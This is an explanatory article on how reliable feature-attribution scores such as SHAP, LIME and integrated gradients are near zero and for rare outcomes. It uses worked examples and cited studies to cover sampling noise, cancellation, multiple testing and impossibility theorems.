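# How reliable are attribution scores near zero and for rare outputs?

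## What an attribution score estimates, and why small scores and few cases are hard

An attribution score estimates how much one part of a machine-learning system contributed to an output. The part may be an input feature (such as a loan applicant's income), a component inside a neural network, or a single example from the training data. Banks use attribution scores to explain why a model rejected an applicant, and researchers use them to work out which parts of a language model perform a given task.

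Most readers look only at the few largest scores, but people also draw conclusions from small ones. An auditor who finds a near-zero score for an applicant's sex may conclude that the lending model ignores sex. A researcher explaining how a model works may leave out a component because its score is near zero. Either can be wrong, especially when the output is rare and there are only a few cases to explain.

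### A rejected loan

*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) examines a model that uses five features to predict whether a Lending Club borrower will default. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for one high-income borrower, too high under a rule that accepts 15% of applications. The average prediction over all applications was 0.14. Relative to that average, the number of recently opened accounts received a score of 0.10 and the borrower's address 0.03, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each received 0.00.

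Merrick and Taly then compared the same borrower with accepted applicants only, whose average was 0.05. Recently opened accounts still ranked first, at 0.11, but debt-to-income ratio rose to 0.03, and credit score and income each rose to 0.02.

Only the comparison group differed between the two sets of scores. Most applications in the full data would also fail the 15% rule, so the first set largely explains how this borrower differs from other people the lender would reject. A rejected applicant would more likely want the second set. Random error cannot explain the difference between the sets, since the margin of error on every score was at most 0.0007.

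### How the main methods produce a score

The loan scores are Shapley values, a device from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the prediction minus an average prediction that serves as the starting point. The calculation reveals the features to the model one at a time, records how far the prediction moves when each one arrives, and averages each feature's movements over all possible orders. For $M$ features,

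$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where $N$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 0.10 with no information, 0.06 with income alone, 0.20 with debt alone and 0.12 with both. Income lowers the prediction by 0.04 when it is added first and by 0.08 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.06. Debt's value, calculated the same way, is +0.08. The two values add up to 0.02, the difference between the prediction with both and the prediction with no information.

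Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP family of methods on this idea. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to substitute a value for it. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, takes these values from background data, a set of reference examples whose average prediction is the starting point for the scores. The choice of substitute values affects the scores. Merrick and Taly give the example of a hiring model that uses only an applicant's sex, in a population where all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, Kernel SHAP assigns 0.10 to sex and 0.00 to lifting. The original SHAP definition assigns 0.05 to each, because it substitutes values typical of people who share the known features, and knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man.

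LIME fits a simple model around one case. For tabular data, it generates artificial cases at random, gives more weight to those near the case of interest, collects predictions for them from the model being explained, and fits a linear model to the results (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical stability indices for LIME*). The linear model's coefficients are the scores. LIME usually keeps only a few features and gives the rest a score of exactly zero.

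Neural networks allow a cheaper approach, because software can compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

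These scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that gradient times input amounts to taking a single step from a baseline of zero. This method can give an important feature a score near zero wherever the model's response is locally flat.

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, so the scores add up to the change in output. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output itself and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, keeping the total constant back to the input.

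Activation patching is an experiment on the network's internal components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) illustrate it in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the model's internal activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while replacing one component's activation with the saved one. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that component carries information about the landmark. The size of the shift is the component's score, and the researcher repeats the procedure for every component of interest. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate these scores with far fewer runs.

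Because so many definitions are in use, attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025) sort attribution methods into seven families by formula and observe that there is no generally accepted ground truth to check them against.

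### Target quantity, sampling noise and approximation error

The target quantity is the exact value that an estimate approximates. For Kernel SHAP, it is the Shapley value for a stated model, case and set of background data. In the loan example, changing the comparison group changed the target quantity, so both sets of scores could be accurate.

An estimate can miss its target because of sampling noise or approximation error. Sampling noise comes from using a finite sample of inputs, perturbations or training runs, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Approximation error is the difference between a fast method's result and the exact value, and more data does not remove it. For example, gradient times input involves no random draws, so it returns the same number every time, but that number can still be far from the effect of removing the feature.

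*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) traces the noise in Kernel SHAP to how it picks combinations of features to test. With 15 features there are more than 32,000 combinations. Given a budget of 1,200 combinations, Kernel SHAP tests the 240 that include or leave out only one or two features, then draws the other 960 at random from the rest, so a second run tests a different 960. On one case from a dataset of dry beans, the four most important features differed across three runs with identical settings.

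The simplest way to measure this noise is to rerun the method without changing anything. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, did this with a model that predicts income from census data. Patel replaced people's exact ages with coarse age bands, in six different ways, and checked whether this moved the score for age further than rerunning the method on the original ages did. With Kernel SHAP it did in all six conditions, by factors of 2.4 to 59. With LIME it did in two. Patel cautions against concluding that banding had no effect in the other four, because each banded run used the same random draws as the run it was compared with. Those results show only that the effect is no larger than LIME's run-to-run variation.

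Approximation error is the same on every run, so a researcher can't detect it by repeating the run and needs an exact or trusted value for comparison. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) combines the two checks. It measures each method's distance from a benchmark, estimates the noise by running the method twice with 200 random feature orders each time, and adjusts the distance for that noise to isolate the method's own discrepancy.

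A score near zero can therefore mean several different things:

- The part has little or no effect on the output, and the score is right.
- The part has real effects that cancel, or another part makes up for it. In a bike-rental model that Merrick and Taly examined, the hour of day averaged a score of only 3 rentals in a prediction of 210, yet it had the largest score, ignoring sign, in over 60% of the comparisons with individual reference cases. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit in which either of two components is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one of them changes nothing, because the other still works.
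- The method has failed. Visani and colleagues applied LIME to a credit model with 100 features and got low, nearly equal scores for most of them, because in so many dimensions LIME's weighting can no longer tell near cases from distant ones. Software settings can also produce zeros. Patel had to switch off a default in Kernel SHAP that selects features and can set the rest to exactly zero.
- The estimate is too noisy to tell from zero.

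A false zero is a score near zero for something whose real effect is not small. Failed methods produce false zeros, and so does noise when it happens to push an estimate close to zero. Cancellation, where positive and negative effects average out to near zero, is harder to classify because the average can be correct and still mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of importance.

### How many cases a small score needs

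The standard deviation $s$ of a set of scores measures how much they vary from case to case. The standard error measures how much their average would vary from one sample of cases to another. It equals $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The signal-to-noise ratio of an average is its true size divided by its standard error.

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, and further in very small samples. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The 95% describes this procedure, but people often misread it as the probability that the true average lies inside one particular interval. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of 55 studies, found such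 misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

The table is for a hypothetical feature whose score averages 0.02 over all cases, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It gives the interval around a sample average of 0.02, the chance that a sample's average has the wrong sign, and the power, which is the chance that a sample's interval excludes zero.

| Cases | Standard error | 95% interval | Wrong sign | Power |
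|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.045 | −0.10 to 0.14 | 33% | 6% |
| 50 | 0.014 | −0.008 to 0.048 | 8% | 28% |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.006 to 0.034 | 0.2% | 80% |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.011 to 0.029 | under 0.001% | over 99% |

With five cases, an analyst would get the direction of the feature's effect wrong about one time in three. Researchers conventionally aim for 80% power, which here takes about $(2.8\times0.1/0.02)^2=196$ cases, where 2.8 is the number of standard errors that must separate the true average from zero. Detecting an effect half the size with the same power would take four times as many cases.

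The bike-rental model shows the same thing with real data, although the sample there consists of reference cases. With 100 reference cases, the average score for the hour of day was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to a range from 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official Kernel SHAP software issued a warning when anyone used more than 100 reference cases.

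These formulas assume independent cases. Patel ran each method three or five times on the same 120 people but used 120 as the sample size, because repeated explanations of one person do not count as extra people. Patel computed intervals with a bootstrap, which repeats an analysis on many datasets drawn with replacement from the original and measures how much the answer varies. Patel drew 2,000 such datasets, keeping each person's repeats together. The bootstrap is useful when no simple formula fits, but it cannot make up for missing cases. If the original sample contains five people, every resample is drawn from the same five.

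An interval that includes zero does not show that an effect is absent. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists against this inference. The five-case interval, for example, also includes an effect of 0.14, seven times the true one. Among other remedies, Halsey recommends an equivalence test, in which the researcher decides beforehand what range of effects is too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If that range were −0.03 to 0.03, the 500-case interval would fall inside it. The 500 cases would then show that the effect is both distinguishable from zero and negligible, which five cases could not.

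### Testing many scores at once

The false-positive rate is the share of components with no effect that a test flags. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 1,000 components with no effect should expect the test to flag about 50. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they had not corrected for multiple tests. The paper reproduces the effect in a language model with random weights, which has learned nothing. It tests many directions in the model's internal activity for a correlation with whether a review is positive, using 300 sentences from film reviews, and some directions pass the 5% threshold.

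The crudest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method, which Patel used, protects equally well against false positives and loses somewhat less power. Both make small effects harder to detect. With 1,000 components and Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00005, detecting the average of 0.02 with 80% power would take about 600 cases instead of 200. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) lists tests for screening thousands of neurons among the tools that statisticians could still develop for this field.

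### The floor under absolute scores

Analysts usually measure a feature's overall importance by averaging the absolute values of its scores. *RoSHAP* (2026) describes ranking by mean absolute SHAP value as the typical way to select features. Taking absolute values keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling, but it also keeps noise from cancelling. If a feature's scores are pure noise, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$, their absolute values average $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8$s$.

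For a standard deviation of 0.1, that floor is 0.08, four times the real average of 0.02 in the example above. The real effect raises the mean absolute score only from 0.080 to 0.081. More cases do not help, because the average just converges to the floor. A pure-noise feature with this spread would rank above one that raised every prediction by 0.05.

The spread might reflect real differences between people. A feature that raises some people's predictions by 0.1 and lowers others' by the same amount does matter, so its mean absolute score should be large. But that score alone can't show whether the spread is real or comes from random sampling. Rerunning the method on the same cases can help, because sampling noise will change between runs while real differences will mostly persist.

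### Rare outcomes

An effect or outcome may never appear in the sample. If an event has probability $p$, the chance that it never occurs in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So when an event has not occurred in $n$ trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about $3/n$ (the rule of three). For example, a component that has no effect on any of 30 randomly chosen prompts could still affect up to about 10% of prompts.

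Drug-safety researchers rely on this rule. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises checking how thoroughly a trial monitored for a side effect before trusting a count of zero. The same caution applies to attribution, because a method that systematically misses an effect can return zero on any number of prompts. The rule also holds for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes, with $n$ as the size of the subgroup. If none of 3,000 patients has a reaction, the upper limit on the reaction rate is 0.1%, but for the 60 of them who are over 80, it is 5%.

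Large datasets can hide the same problem. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 loans, 100 of which defaulted, and wants to know how much a feature contributes to the model's predictions for defaulters. If the feature's scores for those 100 loans have a standard deviation of 0.1, their average has a standard error of 0.01, so an average of 0.02 has a confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.04. Adding 90,000 repaid loans doesn't change that interval. Even if the lender compares defaulters with everyone else, the extra loans reduce the standard error of the difference by less than 1%, while another 100 defaults would reduce it by almost 30%.

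Those 100 cases are also the only examples of default the model was trained on. A traditional rule of thumb for logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, allows one predictor for every ten cases of the rarer outcome. By that rule, 100 defaults would support about ten predictors, whether the lender's data held 10,000 loans or 100,000.

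## When a Shapley value of zero hides a feature that matters

A feature can change a model's output and still have a Shapley value of exactly zero, because the value is an average in which increases and decreases can cancel. This can happen even without sampling noise or approximation error.

### The null-player axiom and its converse

Part of the appeal of Shapley values is that no other scoring method satisfies a certain short list of rules, which *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives as efficiency, symmetry, uninformativeness and additivity. Efficiency means that the scores add up to the prediction minus the starting average. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that contribute identically, and additivity makes the scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of their separate scores. Uninformativeness, better known as the null-player axiom, gives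 zero to any feature that has no effect. In the notation of the Shapley formula,

$$v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)\ \text{ for every } S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\phi_i=0$$

A feature with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the model's output. The value is a weighted sum of differences, and it can be zero because positive and negative terms cancel. People often misread a zero as meaning that the feature has no effect.

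Two yes/no features are enough to show it. Suppose a model produces these outputs, and all four inputs are equally likely in the background data:

| | Feature 2 = 1 | Feature 2 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Feature 1 = 1** | 4 | 0 |
| **Feature 1 = 0** | 2 | 6 |

The average output is 3. To explain the output of 4 at (1,1), the calculation needs the expected output for each set of revealed features. It is 3 with nothing revealed, 2 with feature 1 alone (the average of 4 and 0), 3 with feature 2 alone (the average of 4 and 2), and 4 with both. The scores are therefore

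$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(2-3)+(4-3)\bigr]=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(3-3)+(4-2)\bigr]=1$$

The Shapley values add up to 1, the difference between the output of 4 and the average output of 3, and feature 2 gets all of it. Yet switching feature 1 from 1 to 0 cuts the output from 4 to 2. Feature 1 scores zero because it lowers the expected output by 1 when added first and raises it by 1 when added second, and the Shapley value averages the two.

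Feature 1's score of zero depends on the input and the background data. At (1,0) feature 1 scores −2, and at (0,0) it scores 2. Both features have a mean absolute score of 1 over all four inputs, so an analyst using that measure would rank them equally. (Whether a feature's importance is zero across a whole population is a separate question, with its own statistical tests.) If feature 2 were 1 in three quarters of the background data instead of half, and the features were still independent, feature 1 would score 0.5 at (1,1) under the same model. If feature 2 were 1 in only a quarter, feature 1 would score −0.5.

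### Logically relevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, looked for such failures systematically. They used a standard from logic to judge whether a feature matters, independently of its Shapley value. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

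One of their examples has three yes/no features. Feature 1 acts as a switch: when it is 1 the output copies feature 2, and when it is 0 the output copies feature 3. As a formula,

$$f=x_1x_2+(1-x_1)\,x_3$$

At (1,1,1) the output is 1. Features 1 and 2 together guarantee it, and so do features 2 and 3, so all three features are relevant. But the scores are 0 for feature 1, 0.375 for feature 2 and 0.125 for feature 3. At (1,0,1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient set consists of features 1 and 2, so feature 3 is irrelevant, yet it scores 0.125.

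Huang and Marques-Silva defined four kinds of misleading score and checked for them in all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. The table shows how many functions produce each kind on at least one of their 16 inputs.

| Misleading score | Functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 65,320 | 99.7% |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one, ignoring sign | 40,448 | 61.7% |
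| A relevant feature scores zero | 7,800 | 11.9% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score while a relevant one scores zero | 2,592 | 4.0% |

These shares make the problem look more common than it is for individual predictions, because a function is counted even if the problem occurs for only one of its inputs. Across 1,048,576 combinations of function and input, relevant features received a score of zero 43,008 times, so at most 4.1% of the combinations had the problem.

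Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets and calculated exact scores for all 3,200 possible inputs. No relevant feature scored exactly zero, so exact false zeros may be rare in trained models. But this count leaves out relevant features with scores such as 0.001, which an analyst would probably dismiss just as quickly. Wrong rankings were much more common, with at least one irrelevant feature outscoring a relevant one on 3% to 59% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

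*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), a second paper by the same researchers, shows how to build false zeros into larger models. The construction combines any yes/no function with a copy that uses its own separate features, and adds a switch that selects which of the two supplies the output. When an input gives both copies the same values and makes both output 1, the switch is relevant but its score is exactly zero.

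The proof rests on symmetry. Before the switch is known, the expected output is halfway between the expected outputs of the two copies. Revealing the switch moves it to the selected copy, a change of

$$\tfrac12\bigl(E[f_{\text{selected}}\mid S]-E[f_{\text{other}}\mid S]\bigr)$$

Every set $S$ of revealed features has a mirror-image set in which the two copies are swapped. Both sets are the same size, so they have the same weight in the Shapley formula, but their changes have opposite signs. The weighted changes therefore cancel, and the Shapley value is zero.

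This works for any odd number of features from three upward, but it reveals little about how common false zeros are. For nine features, the paper's lower bound is 65,534 functions with a false zero, out of $2^{512}$ possible functions. The paper describes its bounds as fairly loose, and the true share is unknown.

### Average contribution and guaranteed predictions

A defender of Shapley values can reply that these examples compare two different properties. A Shapley value measures how much a feature moves the average output as features become known, while logical relevance concerns what it takes to guarantee a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva describe this difference themselves, and there is no reason the two should agree for a given feature.

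*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives an example of a feature that matters but has a Shapley value of zero. A college's model predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will do. The prediction is 1 for every honors student. Among other students, it is 7 for arts students from urban households, 4 for arts students from elsewhere, and 0 for everyone in science or the humanities. For an honors student in science from an urban household, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) calculate Shapley values of 0 for honors status, 0.08 for household and −0.5 for field of study in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

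The scores correctly describe how the average prediction changes, even though honors status alone guarantees the prediction of 1 and is therefore logically the only relevant feature. The average prediction over all combinations of features is about 1.42. Learning that a student is in science lowers the expected prediction, because only arts students get more than 1. Learning about honors status lowers the expected prediction if it comes first and raises it if it comes after field of study, and these changes cancel over all orders. The article acknowledges that the other two features determine which prediction a non-honors student gets.

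So the formula matches its definition, and the error is reading zero as "no effect". This reply is stronger for some examples than for others. In the switch function at (1,1,1), flipping feature 1 alone leaves the output at 1, so a score of zero is at least defensible. In the two-feature example, flipping feature 1 halves the output, so the feature clearly matters, even without a logical definition of relevance.

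Létoffé and colleagues give an example with a continuous function of two real-valued features, which answers the possible objection that yes/no features make artificial examples. When the first feature equals 1, the output is 1 whatever the second feature's value. Yet at (1,1), the first feature scores 0 and the second scores 0.5, the whole difference between the output and its average. They also quote a defense of SHAP that cites its contributions to discoveries in leading journals, and respond that popularity cannot establish rigor. Neither argument shows how often a zero misleads in practice. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) still describes the interpretation of Shapley values as feature importance as ambiguous.

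### Repairing the score

Since the trouble comes from averaging outputs, one repair is to keep the Shapley formula and change the quantity that goes into it. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, replace the expected output with a test of sufficiency:

$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing } S \text{ always keeps the output within } \delta \text{ of } f(x)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

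Here $\delta$ is the largest change the analyst is willing to ignore. Under this definition, a feature scores zero if and only if it is irrelevant, so the converse of the null-player axiom holds for the new score. The idea comes from the study of voting power, where a coalition either has enough votes to win or does not.

In the two-feature example, neither feature alone guarantees an output of 4, but both together do, so the repaired scores are 0.5 each and feature 1 no longer gets a false zero. The choice of $\delta$ can bring the zero back. If the analyst ignores changes of up to 2, feature 2 is sufficient on its own, because fixing it limits the output to 4 or 2. Feature 2 then scores 1 and feature 1 scores zero. That zero is correct given the analyst's choice to treat a change from 4 to 2 as too small to count.

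The repair also discards information. Repaired scores are never negative, so they cannot show whether a feature pushed the output up or down. They also don't reflect the size of a change once it exceeds $\delta$. With $\delta$ below 2, both features score 0.5, although flipping feature 1 lowers the output by 2 units and flipping feature 2 lowers it by 4.

The repaired scores are also harder to compute. For some kinds of logical circuit, exact ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in time polynomial in the circuit's size, while Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired scores is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. They also tried a version that takes less computation, replacing the expected output with the probability of getting the same prediction. On six small decision trees, it removed all 43 cases in which SHAP had ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant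 one. But for a model that outputs only 0 or 1, this version amounts to the ordinary calculation, so the same failures can still occur.

A tool called nuSHAP estimates the repaired scores. For complex models, it checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, which makes it fast. For images of handwritten digits, Létoffé and colleagues report an average of 49 seconds, compared with 281 seconds for SHAP. But a set of features can look sufficient just because the sample contains no counterexample, and then a relevant feature may score zero again.

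They also compared the two tools' rankings of the top five features on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1. The mean overlap ranged from 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.00 for the digits dataset. They conclude that the rankings have essentially no correlation, which describes most of the larger datasets better than it describes the iris dataset. Low overlap shows that the choice of definition matters in practice, but not which definition suits a given purpose. *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper from database research, proposes further Shapley-based measures as possible fixes.

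### Impossibility theorems

The repairs above deal with particular failures of Shapley values. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a broader result that also covers integrated gradients. One of its motivating cases is a 2021 study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who wanted to know which eligibility criteria a trial could drop without changing its measured effect on survival. They took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect.

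The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A complete method satisfies the efficiency rule above, with the background data supplying the average:

$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-E[f(X)]$$

Some models are sums of separate functions, one for each feature. A method is linear if, for every such model, it scores each feature as if that feature's function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

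The theorem concerns whether a score can show how a model behaves near a particular input. For example, an analyst may want to know whether the output changes when one feature moves by up to some distance $\delta$ while the others stay fixed. Call a model responsive if the output changes by some meaningful amount, and unresponsive if it does not change at all. The analyst must decide whether the model is responsive or unresponsive using only the scores.

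Even in a linear model, a feature that matters can have a Shapley value of zero. A feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the background average, so an applicant with exactly average income gets a score of zero for income, however heavily the model weights it. For any other applicant, an analyst who knows that the model is linear can divide the score by this difference to recover the coefficient.

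With more flexible models, the analyst cannot work back from the score to how the model responds to the feature. Consider a model with one feature, an input of $x=0$, and background data spread evenly between −1 and 1. Completeness fixes the score at $f(0)$ minus the average output. The models $f(x)=0$ and $f(x)=x$ both score zero, though only the second responds to $x$. A third model that is flat at 0 near $x=0$, but low enough elsewhere to average −1, would score 1 even though it doesn't respond to small changes around $x=0$.

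The general proof works the same way. For any behavior near the input and any score, adjusting the model far from the input can produce that score without changing the nearby behavior. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because when a model uses only one of them, that feature must receive the same score as in the one-feature problem.

A responsive model and an unresponsive one can therefore have identical scores. Suppose the analyst's rule answers "responsive" with probability $h$ when it receives that score. It is right about the responsive model with probability $h$ and right about the unresponsive model with probability $1-h$. So for any rule, the worst-case accuracies on the two kinds of model satisfy

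$$\text{accuracy on responsive}+\text{accuracy on unresponsive}\le 1$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 on each, for a total of exactly 1, without looking at the model.

The theorem has two main conditions. Some of the background data must lie outside the neighborhood of interest, which is almost always true. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior inside the neighborhood with straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not. The proof assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to features with more than a few distinct values. An eligibility criterion that a trial either applies or drops has only two values, but the two-feature example shows that a score of zero can be misleading for such features too.

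The result is about the worst case. Scores come with no guarantee unless the analyst knows more about the model, but real training might produce only well-behaved models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility in two ways. First, they consider simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a range of background data, the sign of the score at $x=1$ contradicts the slope of the curve between 25% and 50% of the time.

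Second, they ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten neural networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved individual features up and down by as much as 10% of their range and recorded the outputs. They checked whether the scores could predict which features the output was most sensitive to and whether raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing.

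The experiments do not fully isolate the theorem's mechanism. Bilodeau and colleagues estimated SHAP scores from 100 background examples and 500 combinations of features, and for images they blocked out groups of pixels, so sampling noise and approximation error may explain part of the poor performance. The sensitivity test was also relative, counting a feature as sensitive if changing it moved the output more than about 80% of comparable changes did. A method could fail this test and still distinguish a large effect from no effect. But the advantage of gradients on some tabular data fits the theory, because a gradient depends only on the model's behavior at the input itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, gradients perfectly separate responsive from unresponsive models.

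### Querying the model directly

They recommend deciding exactly which question matters, then running the model on changed inputs and checking the outputs. In the two-feature example, one extra run shows that feature 1 matters at this input, because setting it to 0 changes the output from 4 to 2.

A continuous feature has infinitely many possible values, so an analyst has to sample them. Suppose that the smallest change worth detecting is $\varepsilon$, that the feature can move by up to $\delta$, and that the output never changes faster than $L$ units per unit of the feature. A bump of height $\varepsilon$ must then be about $2\varepsilon/L$ wide, because its sides can be no steeper than $L$. A random point in the range lands on it with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$, so the chance that at least one of $n$ points does is

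$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

An unresponsive model gives the same output at every point, so this test never produces a false positive. With $L=1$ and a feature that moves by up to 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 in the output, and five runs detect it 92% of the time.

The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features have to change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. With the same settings, a test needs roughly 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting that the model responds to the watermark. At that rate of growth, a 20-pixel watermark would need about 200 million. They also show that, without further knowledge of the model, no other test could do much better in the worst case.

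Changing one feature at a time takes far fewer runs, but it misses joint effects. In the switch function at (1,1,1), flipping either feature 1 or feature 3 alone changes nothing, but flipping both changes the output from 1 to 0. Finding every such effect among 15 yes/no features could require testing all 32,768 combinations. For continuous features, the detection rate also depends on a trustworthy value of $L$. Without one, the output could spike between the sampled points, and no finite number of runs would rule that out.

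## Testing whether a feature's importance is zero

Running a model on changed inputs can show whether that model responds to a feature, but not whether the feature carries information about the outcome, because a model may fail to use an informative feature. A researcher looking for genes that help predict a disease needs a measure of importance that doesn't depend on one model, and a way to test whether that importance is zero.

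### Population importance

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define the population importance of a feature as the predictive performance lost when the feature is withheld:

$$\psi_j=V(f)-V(f_{-j})$$

Here $f$ is the best possible prediction function that uses all the features, $f_{-j}$ is the best possible one without feature $j$, and $V$ is performance in the whole population, such as accuracy or the share of variance explained. In one of their simulations, withholding the most useful of four features lowers the best possible accuracy by 0.236, while withholding either of two irrelevant features does not change it. Population importance is never negative, because the functions that may use an extra feature include all those that don't use it.

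Researchers don't know the best possible predictors, so they train one model with the feature and another without it and compare their performance on test data. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, prove that importance measured in fitted models approaches population importance if both models approach the best possible predictors fast enough. With a modest sample or a poorly chosen model, the measured importance can differ from the population importance.

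A feature can have zero population importance and still be related to the outcome. Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026) note in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* that if two features are perfectly correlated, both have zero importance even if they predict the outcome well, because withholding only one of them doesn't make predictions worse. The Shapley values of such a pair aren't necessarily small, but a feature that is highly correlated with many others will have a small Shapley value. They also note that cancellation can give an important feature a Shapley value near zero, but they think this is unlikely in practice.

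### Why the usual confidence interval fails at zero

An influence function measures the first-order change in a quantity when the population shifts slightly toward a single observation (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). For many estimates, the error is approximately the average influence of the sampled observations. An average of many independent values is close to normally distributed, so the usual confidence interval works, with a standard error based on the spread of the influences.

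Chen, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Zipper*, use a very simple example to show how this breaks down. There are no features, and the question is whether the mean $\mu$ of an outcome is zero. One model can predict any constant, so its best choice is $\mu$, while the other must predict zero. Measured by squared error, the advantage of the first model is

$$\psi=E[Y^2]-E[(Y-\mu)^2]=\mu^2$$

Suppose that a small share $\varepsilon$ of the population moves to the value $y$. The mean changes by $\varepsilon(y-\mu)$, so $\mu^2$ changes by

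$$2\mu(y-\mu)\,\varepsilon+(y-\mu)^2\varepsilon^2$$

For small $\varepsilon$ only the first term matters, so the influence of $y$ is $2\mu(y-\mu)$. If the true mean is 0.5, an observation one unit above it has an influence of 1. If the true mean is 0, every observation has an influence of 0, because the curve $\mu^2$ is flat at its lowest point.

In practice, a researcher would use the training mean $B$ as the first model's prediction and compare the two models' squared errors on test data with mean $A$. The average difference is $2AB-B^2$. For normally distributed data with a variance of 1 and $n$ observations in each set, this estimate has an average of $\mu^2-1/n$ and a variance of $4\mu^2/n+6/n^2$. With 100 observations in each set, that gives:

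| True mean | True importance | Average estimate | Standard deviation of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.103 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.024 |

The average estimate in the second row is negative, although importance can't be negative. This happens because the training mean is never exactly right, and predicting $B$ when the truth is 0 adds 0.01 to the squared error on average.

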